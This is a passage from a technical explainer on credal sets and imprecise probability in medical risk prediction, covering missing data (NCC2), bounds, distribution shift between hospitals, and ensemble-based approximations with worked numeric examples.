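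1. The user declares which variables are MAR. The list may differ between the training records and the new patient, because the reasons for gaps may differ.
2. The software considers every prior in a set with a fixed strength $s$, which Corani and Zaffalon set to 1.
3. For variables that are not on the MAR list, it considers every completion $d$ of the training records and every completion $x$ of the new patient's record. For MAR variables, it ignores the gaps.
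4. It compares the diagnoses in pairs. Diagnosis $c'$ dominates $c''$ if it is more probable in the least favourable combination of priors and completions:

$$\min_x\ \min_d\ \inf_p\ \frac{p(c'\mid d,x)}{p(c''\mid d,x)}>1.$$

5. It removes every dominated diagnosis and outputs the rest.

A small example shows how the test works. A hospital has records of 100 breathless patients, with fever as the only finding:

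| | Fever | No fever | Not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 36 | 12 | 12 |
| Heart failure | 8 | 24 | 8 |

The next patient has a fever. If the gaps are MAR, naive Bayes without a prior makes pneumonia 4.5 times as probable as heart failure. In the completion least favourable to pneumonia, none of the 12 pneumonia patients with blank records had a fever, and all 8 of the heart failure patients with blank records did. There are then 36 feverish patients with pneumonia and 16 with heart failure. The least favourable prior adds one imaginary feverish patient with heart failure, which makes the ratio 36/17, or about 2.1. Pneumonia still dominates, so the output is pneumonia alone.

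If nobody took the next patient's temperature and the reason is unknown, NCC2 must also include the completion without a fever. Without a fever, the least favourable ratio for pneumonia is 12/33, so pneumonia no longer dominates. Heart failure doesn't dominate either, because of the completion with a fever, so the output contains both. But if the thermometer was broken, the user can declare the missing value MAR. NCC2 then leaves fever out of the calculation, the ratio is 60/41, and pneumonia dominates again.

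With many findings, the number of completions is enormous, but the software does not have to list them. For each pair of diagnoses, the worst completion of the training records gives the lowest possible count to one and the highest possible count to the other, as in the example. Corani and Zaffalon also give a fast, exact method for completing the new patient's record. Both shortcuts assume that findings are independent given the diagnosis, which is often false in medicine. Two signs of the same infection would count as separate evidence, and neither the set of priors nor the set of completions accounts for that error.

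### What the NCC2 experiments found

Corani and Zaffalon tested NCC2 on 18 complete public data sets, few of them medical, from which they deleted values themselves. In one series they deleted 5% of all values at random. In the other, the chance of deletion depended on the value, and different values disappeared from the training and test records. They ran NCC2 twice, once with every variable declared MAR and once with none, and compared it with naive Bayes. The table covers the random deletions, for which naive Bayes was right in 80.5% of cases overall:

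| | All variables declared MAR | No variables declared MAR |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where NCC2 named a single class | 91.1% | 33.0% |
| Accuracy of naive Bayes in those cases | 83.2% | 92.2% |
| Accuracy of naive Bayes in the undecided cases | 48.4% | 74.2% |

Naive Bayes was less accurate in the undecided cases on all 18 data sets, so NCC2 did identify harder cases. Among cases where naive Bayes gave its answer a probability above 90%, NCC2 with all variables declared MAR left 1.5% undecided. Naive Bayes was right in only 54% of those, compared with 94% of the rest, so accepting every answer with a probability above 90% would have missed these harder cases. In a small set of heart-scan records, with 67 training cases, NCC2 left undecided every case in which naive Bayes gave a probability below 75%, and naive Bayes did no better than guessing in those cases.

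The right-hand column also shows that NCC2 was too cautious. With no variables declared MAR, it returned more than one class in two thirds of cases, although naive Bayes was right in about three quarters of those cases. On data sets with more than two classes (8.8 on average), these undecided outputs averaged six classes. They included the true class 97.9% of the time, but a list that long would help a doctor little. When Corani and Zaffalon tripled the rate of value-dependent deletions in one data set with 40 variables, the share of decided cases fell from 54.3% to 1.2%. Keeping only the 14 most useful variables raised it to 10.2%, and declaring half of those MAR raised it to 58.5%. They don't report accuracy after the MAR declaration, so it is unclear how many of the additional answers were right.

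Partial knowledge about a missing value can help without a MAR assumption. Corani and Zaffalon also studied a set of eucalyptus tree records that already had missing values. The rating of the tree's vigour was missing in 35 test cases, and NCC2 returned all five classes for each, although naive Bayes classified them correctly. Every class had at least one rating that never occurred with it in the training data, so filling the gap with that rating made the class look impossible. When the researchers limited the missing rating to five of its seven possible values, NCC2 named the correct class in 32 of the 35 cases. Corani and Zaffalon give a medical equivalent in which a doctor orders exam B only when exam A is positive. A missing result for B after a negative A does not mean that B could have had any result, so the software should record the plausible results instead of a blank.

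The best argument for NCC2 comes from an experiment on inferring the party of 435 members of the United States Congress from three votes. The researchers hid two of the votes of certain members of one party in the training data, and two of the votes of certain members of the other party in the test data. The affected records looked the same in both sets but belonged to opposite parties. Cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the training data for testing, put the accuracy of naive Bayes at 88.2%, but its accuracy on the test data was 71.4%. With no variables declared MAR, NCC2 left some test cases undecided, and naive Bayes was right in only 37.1% of these. Where NCC2 named a single party, it was right in 99.2% of those test cases, close to the 100% from cross-validation. With all variables declared MAR, NCC2 decided every case and did no better than naive Bayes, so the set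 of priors alone gave no protection against the change in which members' votes were missing.

Corani and Zaffalon call this an extreme example because it depends on a deliberate reversal between the training and test data. Something similar could happen if one hospital skips a test in patients who look well and another skips it in patients too ill to move. Cross-validation at the first hospital would not reveal the danger. Experiments with artificially deleted values cannot show how often real hospitals differ this sharply.

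### Are worst-case bounds too wide?

Critics usually object that these bounds are too wide to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds in 1953 for surveys with missing answers and abandoned them because the results were often so conservative. The problem is worse when researchers compare two treatments, because each patient's outcome under the treatment they didn't receive is always missing. The bounds on the difference in risk are then 100 percentage points wide and can't show which treatment is better.

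The most common alternative is multiple imputation, which fills in the missing values several times and combines the results. Donald Rubin, the statistician who developed it, called it the method of choice when one organisation prepares data for others to analyse. In the readmission example, imputation under MAR would give a rate of about 10%, with a confidence interval of a few points on either side. Manski objects that drawing more values brings the estimate closer to the true rate only if the imputed outcomes have the same average as the missing ones. He quotes a rare admission by the US Census Bureau that it does not know how close its imputed answers are to the real ones. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), Manski blames the popularity of exact estimates on incentives, because both scientists and the public reward strong, simple findings.

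Manski's criticism applies to imputation under indefensible assumptions, but multiple imputation does not have to assume that data are missing at random. An analyst can impute higher readmission rates for the lost patients, or use recorded features such as age and earlier admissions to make better guesses. The worst-case bounds treat the possibility that all 200 lost patients were readmitted the same as the possibility that 30 were. If a hospital has good records on its lost patients, imputation will often be closer to the truth than either end of the interval.

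A sensitivity analysis can combine the two approaches. If $q$ is the readmission rate among the lost patients, the overall rate is $0.08+0.2q$. Suppose the hospital will pay for home visits if the overall rate exceeds 15%. That happens only if $q$ is above 35%, which is three and a half times the rate among the other patients. The staff can discuss whether such a rate is believable. If they are sure that $q$ is at most 30%, the missing outcomes do not affect the decision. Manski and Molinari criticise sensitivity analyses that report a few exact estimates, each based on a strong assumption that there is no good reason to think realistic. Varying $q$ over its whole credible range avoids this problem and gives the same 9–14% as the bounds in the table.

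Some uses still require a single number. Manski suggests the midpoint of the interval because it minimizes the worst-case error in large samples. For the interval from 8% to 28%, the midpoint is 18%, which can be wrong by at most 10 percentage points, while the MAR estimate of 10% could be wrong by 18. But a rate of 18% would mean that half of the lost patients came back, five times the rate among the others, which is hard to believe. The midpoint makes more sense after the analyst has narrowed the interval. For the range from 9% to 14%, the midpoint is 11.5%, and the error is at most 2.5 points if the assumed limits are right.

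## Allowing for a different hospital or a later year

A model fitted to complete records can still be wrong about patients at another hospital or in a later year, because the records describe only the hospital and years they came from. The analyst therefore has to state how the new patients might differ and include every distribution consistent with that statement. Any such statement rules out some changes, and if one of those happens, the range of risks computed from these distributions can be wrong.

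### A range for prevalence

Often doctors can say roughly how common a disease is in their hospital. Suppose a model gives a patient a risk of 20% at a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease, and the prevalence at the new hospital is somewhere between 5% and 20%. If the signs of the disease are the same in both places, Bayes' rule multiplies the patient's odds by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old ones:

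$$\frac{r'}{1-r'}=\frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)},$$

where $r$ and $\pi$ are the old risk and prevalence, and $r'$ and $\pi'$ the new ones. A risk of 20% means odds of 0.25, and a prevalence of 10% means odds of 0.111. At a prevalence of 5%, the patient's odds become 0.25 × 0.0526/0.111 = 0.118, which is a risk of 10.6%. At a prevalence of 20%, they become 0.25 × 0.25/0.111 = 0.5625, which is a risk of 36%. The risk rises steadily with the prevalence, so the range is 10.6% to 36%.

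Every patient's odds change by the same factor in this set, so the order of patients by risk stays the same. This amounts to keeping the calibration slope at 1 and letting the intercept vary, here from −0.75 to 0.81. The model for aortic repairs had an intercept of 1.633 at its second hospital. If the prevalence had been 10% at the first hospital, it would have had to be 36% at the second to explain that intercept.

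Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested a correction of this kind on 30 medical image tasks. They trained networks on existing images and applied them to test sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as common as the rarest. Without a correction, calibration got worse as the shift grew. When they recalibrated the networks, weighting each class by its new prevalence divided by its old one, the calibration error stayed close to zero. In two-class tasks, the share of wrong decisions fell by an average of 25%. The correction also worked when the prevalences they supplied were slightly wrong. It is still rare in practice, and only one of 53 papers that used the same data mentioned recalibration.

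However, the experiment favoured the method. Godau and colleagues created each shift by choosing which images to include, so the images of diseased patients looked the same before and after. At a real hospital, an earlier stage of the disease or a different scanner could change the images too. The method also requires that the disease causes the image. This suits diagnosis but seldom holds when a model predicts a future event from causes such as age and smoking.

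### Adding, removing and replacing patients

An analyst who can't say what will change can still assume a limit on how much will change. Suppose 20 of 100 patients with the same record have the disease, and let $p_0$ be the original distribution.

**Contamination** assumes that a share $\varepsilon$ of the new patients may come from any distribution $q$ at all:

$$Q=\{(1-\varepsilon)p_0+\varepsilon q\},\qquad \underline{P}(A)=(1-\varepsilon)p_0(A),\qquad \overline{P}(A)=(1-\varepsilon)p_0(A)+\varepsilon.$$

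Setting $\varepsilon=0.1$ replaces ten typical patients out of 100 with ten patients of any kind. The 90 who stay include 18 with the disease, so the risk is between 18%, if none of the new patients has it, and 28%, if all ten do.

**A ball** contains every distribution within a distance $\delta$ of the original. With total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event, the set is

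$$Q=\{p:\ |p(A)-p_0(A)|\le\delta\ \text{for every event }A\}.$$

With $\delta=0.1$, any ten others may replace any ten patients, so the risk is between 10% and 30%. Chau and colleagues describe other distances that fit the same pattern, including the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another.

**A reweighting bound** lets no kind of patient become more than $1/\alpha$ times as common as before:

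$$Q=\{p:\ p(\omega)\le p_0(\omega)/\alpha\ \text{for every kind of patient }\omega\}.$$

Suppose 20 of 100 patients have the disease. With $\alpha=0.9$, any ten patients may leave without being replaced. If all ten have the disease, the risk among the remaining 90 is 10/90, or 11%, and if none do, it is 20/90, or 22%.

These sets treat rare and common diseases quite differently:

| Set | Original risk 2% | Original risk 20% | Original risk 50% |
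|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of 5–20% instead of 10% | 1.0–4.4% | 10.6–36% | 32–69% |
| Contamination, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 1.8–11.8% | 18–28% | 45–55% |
| Total variation ball, $\delta=0.1$ | 0–12% | 10–30% | 40–60% |
| Reweighting, $\alpha=0.9$ | 0–2.2% | 11–22% | 44–56% |

Contamination lets a rare disease become common, because all the newcomers may have it. Reweighting keeps rare diseases rare and rules out anything that never happened in the original data, so it would be a poor choice for a hospital that expects an imported infection. Corsato, Pelessoni and Vicig (2019), in *Nearly-Linear Uncertainty Measures*, study the reweighting bound as the pari-mutuel model, a name that comes from betting on horses. They place it and contamination in a single family, in which the upper probability is $b\,p_0(A)+c$ as long as that is below one. Here $c$ determines how high the risk of a very rare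 event can go, and $b$ determines how fast the upper probability rises with $p_0(A)$.

The range of possible risks depends on whether the analyst applies the contamination limit to patients with one particular record or to the whole hospital. Suppose 1% of patients have this record, 0.2% have both the record and the disease, and contamination replaces 10% of all patients with newcomers. If all the newcomers have this record, the risk for a patient with the record could be as low as 0.9 × 0.002/(0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1), or about 2%, if none of them have the disease, and as high as 93% if they all do. A limit that seems modest for a hospital can therefore leave an individual patient's risk almost unconstrained. The prevalence set avoids this problem because it allows only one number to change.

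Distances have also been criticised as hard to interpret. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, argue that researchers often choose them for mathematical convenience, and that models trained for the worst distribution in such a ball are often too conservative. A ball can also be used without training for its worst distribution. In a related setting, *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) keeps the whole range of expected losses instead of minimising only the highest.

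### Conditional value at risk

The reweighting bound is easier to interpret when it describes groups of patients. If the new hospital's patients could make up at least a share $\alpha$ of the old hospital's patients, no kind of patient can be more than $1/\alpha$ times as common as before. To find the worst such group, let $\mu(Z)$ be the model's average error for patients with characteristics $Z$. The highest average error in any group of size $\alpha$ or larger is

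$$W_\alpha=\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}E\big[\max(\mu(Z)-\eta,0)\big]\right\}.$$

This is the conditional value at risk, the average of the worst share $\alpha$ of the errors. In finance, the same quantity is used for investment losses and is also called expected shortfall. *Risk measures under model uncertainty* (2022) defines it by this same limit of $1/\alpha$ on reweighting.

Suppose a model's average error is 0.05 for 70% of patients, 0.10 for another 20%, and 0.40 for the remaining 10%. The overall average is 0.095. The worst fifth of patients consists of the 10% with an error of 0.40 and an equal number with an error of 0.10, so $W_{0.2}$ is 0.25. If a hospital can accept an average error of up to 0.15, the smallest $\alpha$ for which $W_\alpha$ is acceptable is 45%. Li and colleagues call this threshold a certificate of robustness, because every group larger than that has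 an acceptable average error. A threshold of 45% is poor because the average error could exceed 0.15 in a group that makes up almost half of the patients.

Li and colleagues applied the method to 4,788 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can differ tenfold between patients. They compared four models that predict the dose from clinical and genetic data. In the worst 5% of patients, the error was up to six times the average, and simple linear regression did about as well as the more complex models. They chose 5% to cover patients of every race aged 50 or over, since the smallest of these groups made up 5% of patients.

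Their evidence that the method can predict performance in later years comes from satellite images. They compared four models that classified buildings and land use, using only images from before 2014. One model had the lowest average loss, but another did best on the worst-group calculation. The second model also had the lowest loss of the four on images from 2016 to 2018 (2.84, against 2.94 for the model with the best average). The difference was much larger for images from Africa (3.08 against 4.46). They report no comparable test with hospital records.

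The choice of $Z$ determines which changes the set allows. If $Z$ contains only recorded features, the set covers covariate shift alone. Including the outcome in $Z$ also allows the risk for given features to change, but gives much more pessimistic results. The average error for each $Z$ has to be estimated with a second model, which may be wrong about small groups.

### Mixtures of the hospitals seen in training

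Records from several hospitals show which differences actually occur. If hospital $j$ contributes a share $w_j$ of the new population, a patient with record $x$ has a risk of

$$p_w(y\mid x)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(x)\,p_j(y\mid x)}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j(x)}.$$

Under any mixture of the training hospitals, the risk for a given record is between the lowest and highest risk for that record at those hospitals. The set therefore allows the risk for given features to change, but only within that range. Mixtures of past years have the same limit. If the prevalence of a disease was 8%, 10% and 12% in three successive years, no mixture of those years has a prevalence of 14%, which would continue the trend.

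Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Learning Theory*, describe several ways to get a set from a collection of training sets. Applied to the three hospitals with the breathless patients, they give different ranges for embolism:

| Construction | Probability of embolism |
|---|---|
| Mixtures of the three hospitals | 15–28% |
| Lowest and highest frequency of each diagnosis | 15–28% |
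| 10% contamination of each hospital, then mixtures | 13.5–35.2% |
| Highest probability of each diagnosis, rescaled so that the largest is 1, used as upper limits | 0–47% |

The first two ranges are equal, but the second set is larger. It includes a distribution with heart failure at 47%, pneumonia at 25% and embolism at 28%, so pneumonia no longer dominates embolism.

The frequency method also has a flaw when a diagnosis never occurs at one of the hospitals. Caprio and colleagues use the lowest frequency above zero as the lower probability, to avoid ignoring a diagnosis that has been observed somewhere. In their example, a value appears in a third of the cases in one training set and in none of the cases in the other. Its lower probability is therefore one third, so the credal set excludes the second training set's own distribution.

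### What credal learning theory guarantees

Ordinary learning theory gives an upper limit on a model's error rate when the training cases and the new cases come from one distribution. Caprio and colleagues extend such limits to credal sets. In the simplest case, the analyst has a finite list of candidate models, at least one of which makes no errors, and picks the one with the fewest errors on $n$ labelled cases. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its true error rate is then at most

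$$\frac{\ln B+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $B$ is the number of candidates whose error rate exceeds the limit under at least one extreme point of the credal set. The classical formula uses the total number of candidates instead. The credal set helps only if some candidates stay within the limit under every extreme point.

In a simulation with 100 candidates and $\delta=0.05$, this lowered the limit from 76.0% to 74.5% with ten cases, and from 7.60% to 7.56% with 100 cases. Caprio and colleagues also proved limits for situations where every candidate makes some errors and for infinite lists of candidates, but tested the theory only on simulated data.

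The main theorem requires the $n$ labelled cases to come from the new hospital, so it gives no guarantee for a hospital that has not yet recorded any outcomes. A corollary covers a model fitted at one hospital in the set and used at another. It adds the diameter of the set, which is the largest total variation distance between two members, to the error limit. González-García and colleagues show that the diameter of a set spanned by a few distributions is the largest distance between any two of those distributions. The probabilities of the three diagnoses differ most between hospitals 2 and 3, where the distance is 0.30. If their full distributions of records and diagnoses were also 0.30 apart, an error limit of 5% at one would become 35% at the other. In the simulation just described, the extreme distributions hardly overlapped, so the diameter was almost 1 and the corollary would have guaranteed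 nothing.

All these results except the classical limit assume that the true distribution is in the set. Caprio and colleagues point to existing tests that could check this, but leave guaranteeing it to future work. They also count every error equally, even though a missed embolism is usually far worse than an unnecessary scan.

### Letting the user choose the degree of caution

A developer who trains a single model has to decide whether it should do well on average or at the worst hospital. In *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024) argue that this decision belongs to the doctors who will use the model, since they know more about where they work. Their method gives the model an extra input $\lambda$, which the user sets between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average error over the training hospitals for $\lambda=0$, the error at the worst hospital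 for $\lambda=1$, and the conditional value at risk over hospitals for values in between. If the error rates at four hospitals were 5%, 10%, 15% and 30%, the quantity to minimise would be 15% at $\lambda=0$, 22.5% (the average of the worst two) at $\lambda=0.5$, and 30% at $\lambda=1$.

Training has to produce good predictions for every $\lambda$ at once:

1. The software draws a sample of caution levels.
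2. For each level, it calculates the model's error at every training hospital and combines these errors into the conditional value at risk.
3. It works out which change to the model would reduce each of these values, and looks for a compromise that makes none of them worse.
4. It makes a small change in that direction and repeats the process until no such compromise remains.

Singh and colleagues prove that the resulting model approaches the best possible one for the user's chosen level as the number of patients per hospital and the number of sampled levels grow. This guarantee holds only for a hospital whose patient distribution is a mixture of the training hospitals' distributions.

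They measured regret, the gap between a model's error and that of the best model for the user's level of caution, and reported the largest regret across all levels. When they predicted bicycle rentals in a later year, the largest regret was 0.42 for their method, 0.66 for a model trained for the worst case and 4.81 for one trained for the average. None of their experiments used medical data.

Their most relevant experiment for medicine involved concept shift. The task was to tell low digits from high ones, and the digits' colour was a clue whose meaning varied between environments. In most of the training environments it pointed one way, and in a few it pointed the other way:

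| Method | Usual meaning of colour | Colour uninformative | Meaning reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the average | 96.1% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Trained for the worst case | 54.1% | 64.5% | 75.5% |
| User chooses the caution | 95.8% | 69.5% | 70.3% |

The last row seems to combine the benefits of low and high caution because it uses low caution in the first environment and high caution in the other two. To get this accuracy at a new hospital, a doctor would have to know which kind of environment it was, and a wrong choice of $\lambda$ could lose much of the benefit.

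Singh and colleagues acknowledge that users may struggle to say how cautious they want to be. They considered letting users weight the hospitals directly, but rejected this because the weights would be hard to interpret and users might favour the hospitals where prediction is easiest. But a doctor who knows that the new hospital resembles hospital 3 can't express this through a single caution level. The level also doesn't specify how strongly to avoid severe outcomes for individual patients. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses separate parameters for these two kinds of caution.

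### How large should the set be?

Three hospitals are too few to show how much hospitals vary. If a fourth is a random draw from the same population of hospitals, each of the four is equally likely to have the highest or the lowest risk of embolism, so the chance that the fourth falls outside the range of the other three is 1/4 + 1/4, or 50%. With 19 known hospitals the chance would be 10%, and with 39 it would be 5%. These figures ignore sampling error and apply to a single risk. With several diagnoses, a hospital can lie outside the set of mixtures even if each of its risks is within the range.

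One remedy is to base the radius of a ball on the distances between known hospitals. Hospitals 2 and 3 are both at a distance of 0.15 from hospital 1. A ball of that radius around hospital 1 gives a risk of embolism between 5% and 35%, compared with 15–28% for mixtures. The ball includes many distributions unlike that of any real hospital, and the fourth hospital still has a one-in-three chance of being farther from hospital 1 than the other two are.

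It is often easier to ask how large a change would alter the decision than to set an exact boundary for the credal set. Suppose doctors treat patients whose risk is above 15%. For the patient with a 20% risk where prevalence is 10%, the risk falls below 15% only if the new prevalence is below 7.3%, or if contamination exceeds 25%. The doctors can then discuss whether their prevalence could be that low, using local records or a disease registry if these are informative. This check must consider the right kind of change, because a sensible limit on prevalence doesn't protect against a change in the signs of the disease.

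### When the risk for the same record changes

Records without outcomes show how the mix of patients differs between hospitals. They need not show whether the same record now goes with a different risk. Take again the test that is right for 90% of ill and 90% of healthy patients. At the old hospital, where 10% of patients have the disease, 18% test positive and the risk after a positive test is 50%. At the new hospital, 26% test positive. Two explanations fit this equally well:

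| | Prevalence | False alarms among healthy patients | Risk after a positive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disease is more common | 20% | 10% | 69% |
| The test gives more false alarms | 10% | 19% | 35% |

An analyst who assumed prevalence shift would raise the risk estimate from 50% to 69%, when the true risk might have fallen to 35%. More test results without diagnoses would not show which explanation is right, because both predict the same share of positive tests. Even if that share had stayed at 18% at the new hospital, the risk could have changed, because prevalence could have risen while the test became less sensitive.

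A direct way to allow for concept shift is to limit the change in each patient's odds to a factor $\Gamma$ in either direction:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\cdot\frac{r}{1-r}\ \le\ \frac{r'}{1-r'}\ \le\ \Gamma\cdot\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

With $\Gamma=2$, a risk of 20% becomes a range of 11% to 33%. The formula resembles the one for prevalence, but the factor may now differ from patient to patient, so patients' ranking by risk can change. For example, earlier treatment might halve the odds for patients with a fever and leave other patients' odds unchanged. The value of $\Gamma$ has to come from comparisons between hospitals that did record outcomes, or from medical judgement.

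Checking a few outcomes is far more informative. If doctors at the new hospital checked whether 50 patients who tested positive were actually ill, they would expect to find about 35 ill under the first explanation and about 17 under the second. Random variation would rarely make the two explanations hard to tell apart.

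## Approximating the set with an ensemble or one network

The credal sets so far had either a formula for their bounds or few enough extreme points to check one at a time. Credal sets of neural networks, the usual models for medical images, have neither. Even ResNet18, a small network that several of the studies below use, has about 11 million adjustable weights, and every setting of those weights is a different model. Finding the exact lower and upper probability of a diagnosis would require searching all the settings that fit the training data nearly as well as the best one (the relative-likelihood criterion). No known method can do this reliably in so many dimensions. Bayesian updating has the same problem because it averages over every setting.

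Researchers approximate the credal set by training several networks, or altering a single one, and using the predictions as a sample from the set. If every network in the sample is plausible, the sampled range of risks can't be wider than the set's exact range, but it may be much narrower.

### From several outputs to one set

Suppose three networks give these probabilities for the same chest scan:

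| | Heart failure | Pneumonia | Embolism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Network 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Network 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Range | 0.4–0.6 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.1–0.3 |

There are two common ways to turn the outputs $p_1,\dots,p_M$ of $M$ networks into a credal set. Class-wise intervals, often called a box, allow every distribution that stays within the range for each diagnosis. The convex hull allows only weighted averages of the outputs:

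$$Q_{\text{box}}=\Big\{p:\ \min_i p_i(y)\le p(y)\le\max_i p_i(y)\ \text{for every }y\Big\},\qquad Q_{\text{hull}}=\Big\{\sum_i w_ip_i:\ w_i\ge 0,\ \sum_i w_i=1\Big\}.$$

The box includes the distribution (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) because each probability is within its range, but the hull excludes it. Only network 1 gives heart failure 60%, so a weighted average can reach 60% only by putting all the weight on network 1, which makes the other two probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Inside the triangle of all distributions, the hull is a smaller triangle and the box is a hexagon with twice the hull's area. With only two outcomes, the two sets are identical.

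The hull adds less to what the networks predicted, but most methods use the box because the time needed to calculate its uncertainty doesn't grow with the number of networks. The box may also be slightly better for recognising unfamiliar images. Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained five networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and showed them pictures of clothing. The clothing got a higher uncertainty score than a familiar photograph in 95.1% of pairs with the box and 94.1% with the hull.

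### What disagreement between networks measures

Their uncertainty score was the entropy difference, a common measure of the epistemic uncertainty in a credal set:

$$U(Q)=\max_{p\in Q}H(p)-\min_{p\in Q}H(p),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

For the three networks above, the most spread-out distribution in the box is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), with an entropy of 1.57 bits, and the least spread-out is network 1's output, with 1.30 bits. The difference, calculated before rounding, is 0.28 bits, compared with 0.25 for the hull. Ordinary ensembles usually use another measure, the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions, which is 0.05 bits here. The two measures have different scales, so comparisons between patients are meaningful only when they use the same measure.

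The entropy difference can vary greatly between intervals of the same width. It is 0.32 bits for a risk between 5% and 15%, but only 0.007 bits for a risk between 45% and 55%, because entropy hardly changes near 50%. With two outcomes, the width of the interval is a better measure.

Any measure we choose can only reflect differences between the networks. The networks in an ordinary ensemble have the same design and training data, but differ in their random starting weights and the random order of the training cases. They disagree about a patient when the data don't determine the prediction, so it depends on these random choices. Because they learn from the same data, they may also agree on a prediction that is wrong at another hospital.

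Suppose tumour tissue looks purple and healthy tissue looks pink on one laboratory's scanner. Five networks trained on that laboratory's slides may all learn to rely on colour. At a laboratory whose scanner makes everything purple, the five might then give healthy tissue probabilities of being a tumour that range from perhaps 93% to 97%. Training 50 networks instead of five would not help, because all 50 would learn from the same slides.

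Ordinary ensembles also tend to understate the uncertainty that the training data leave unresolved. Löhr and colleagues point out that the networks cluster around the best-fitting model, so they miss many models that fit nearly as well. Most of the methods below therefore try to make the networks differ in more useful ways, but CreWare compares the new patient with the training data.

| Method | Training needed | What widens the set |
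|---|---|---|
| Credal wrapper | Several ordinary networks | Random starts that lead to different predictions |
| Credal Bayesian deep learning | Several Bayesian networks | Priors or likelihoods that lead to different predictions |
| Relative-likelihood ensemble | Several networks, some stopped early | A lower likelihood threshold |
| Decalibration | None beyond the existing network | A lower likelihood threshold, or a prediction near 50% |
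| CreDRO | Several networks, each slightly slower to train | Predictions that change with the emphasis on hard cases |
| CreWare | One network, plus stored training examples | Few similar training examples |

### Ensembles with different starts, priors and fits

The credal wrapper is the simplest method. It uses the lowest and highest probability for each class from an ordinary ensemble, so a hospital that already has an ensemble needs no further training. Wang and colleagues took about an hour and three quarters to train five networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 with one graphics processor. The wrapper's sets widen only when networks trained from different random starts disagree, so it would give a narrow and wrong interval in the example with the purple slides.

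In *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023) vary the assumptions behind Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of a single setting. The developer chooses several priors for the weights and several likelihoods, which describe how outcomes vary around the network's prediction. Each pair of a prior and a likelihood needs its own network, so three priors and two likelihoods need six. The credal set consists of the resulting predictions and their mixtures. Every network in the set is an approximation because the exact posteriors are intractable.

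This method takes the most computation of the six. In a comparison in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, training ten Bayesian networks took more than 20 times as long as CreWare. Caprio and colleagues consider the extra computation acceptable for safety-critical uses, and advise developers who care most about speed to use ordinary networks. In one test, they modeled how glucose and insulin levels change for an artificial pancreas, a system that measures blood glucose and adjusts the insulin dose automatically. They report better results than with an ensemble of Bayesian networks and attribute the improvement to better estimates of uncertainty. This is encouraging for a device that must act on its predictions, but it is only indirect evidence about diagnosis at a new hospital.

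The priors are also hard to choose on medical grounds. The ten networks in the comparison had priors on their weights with standard deviations from 0.1 to 3.0. Medical knowledge can help a doctor judge whether a prevalence of 5% to 20% is plausible, but not whether that range of standard deviations is wide enough.

To build a relative-likelihood ensemble, Löhr and colleagues first train one network as well as they can and treat it as the best fit. They stop training each further network when its likelihood reaches a chosen fraction of the best network's. With a threshold of 0.8 and five networks, the targets are 0.8, 0.85, 0.9, 0.95 and 1. To keep the networks different, they add a large constant to the output for a different class in each one, so that each network starts by giving its class nearly all the probability. The credal set therefore contains nearly every distribution at the start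 and shrinks during training. In an ordinary ensemble, every network starts by giving the classes nearly equal probabilities, so the set is small even before training.

Löhr and colleagues tested whether the sets contained the true probabilities, which requires data with known probabilities. One of their datasets consists of MRI scans that several radiologists had rated for image quality, so the share of radiologists who gave each rating could serve as its true probability. The relative-likelihood sets reached the high end of the coverage range, but they were wider. The ratings concern image quality, however, not the patient's diagnosis.

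Wider sets did not make unfamiliar images easier to recognise. After training on CIFAR-10, Löhr and colleagues compared its photographs with pictures of house numbers:

| Likelihood threshold | Pairs in which the house number had the higher uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 94.8% |
| 0.8 | 90.6% |
| 0.4 | 73.9% |
| 0.2 | 58.2% |

A low threshold admits networks that fit poorly. These disagree even about familiar photographs, so the sets become wide for every photograph. A hospital that wants its sets to contain the true risk may therefore need a different threshold from one that wants a warning about unusual patients.

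### Stretching the predictions of one network

Training an ensemble is often impossible for a very large model, or for a commercial one whose weights are secret. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, build the set from a single trained network. They add a constant $t$ to its output for one class, on the logit scale, which turns a predicted probability $p$ into

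$$p(t)=\frac{p\,e^{t}}{1-p+p\,e^{t}}.$$

The software then finds the lowest and highest $t$ at which the likelihood of the training data is still at least $\alpha$ times its original value. Those two values give the interval for that class, and the software repeats the search for every other class. Shifting all the classes at once would cover more possibilities but make the lower bounds much harder to find.

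The method needs only the network's outputs and the correct answers for the training cases, so the network doesn't have to be retrained. Hofman and colleagues could therefore apply it to TabPFN, a large pretrained model for tabular data, and to models that match images with text, for which ensembles would have been impractical. On CIFAR-10, the method was slightly worse than ensembles at recognising unfamiliar images.

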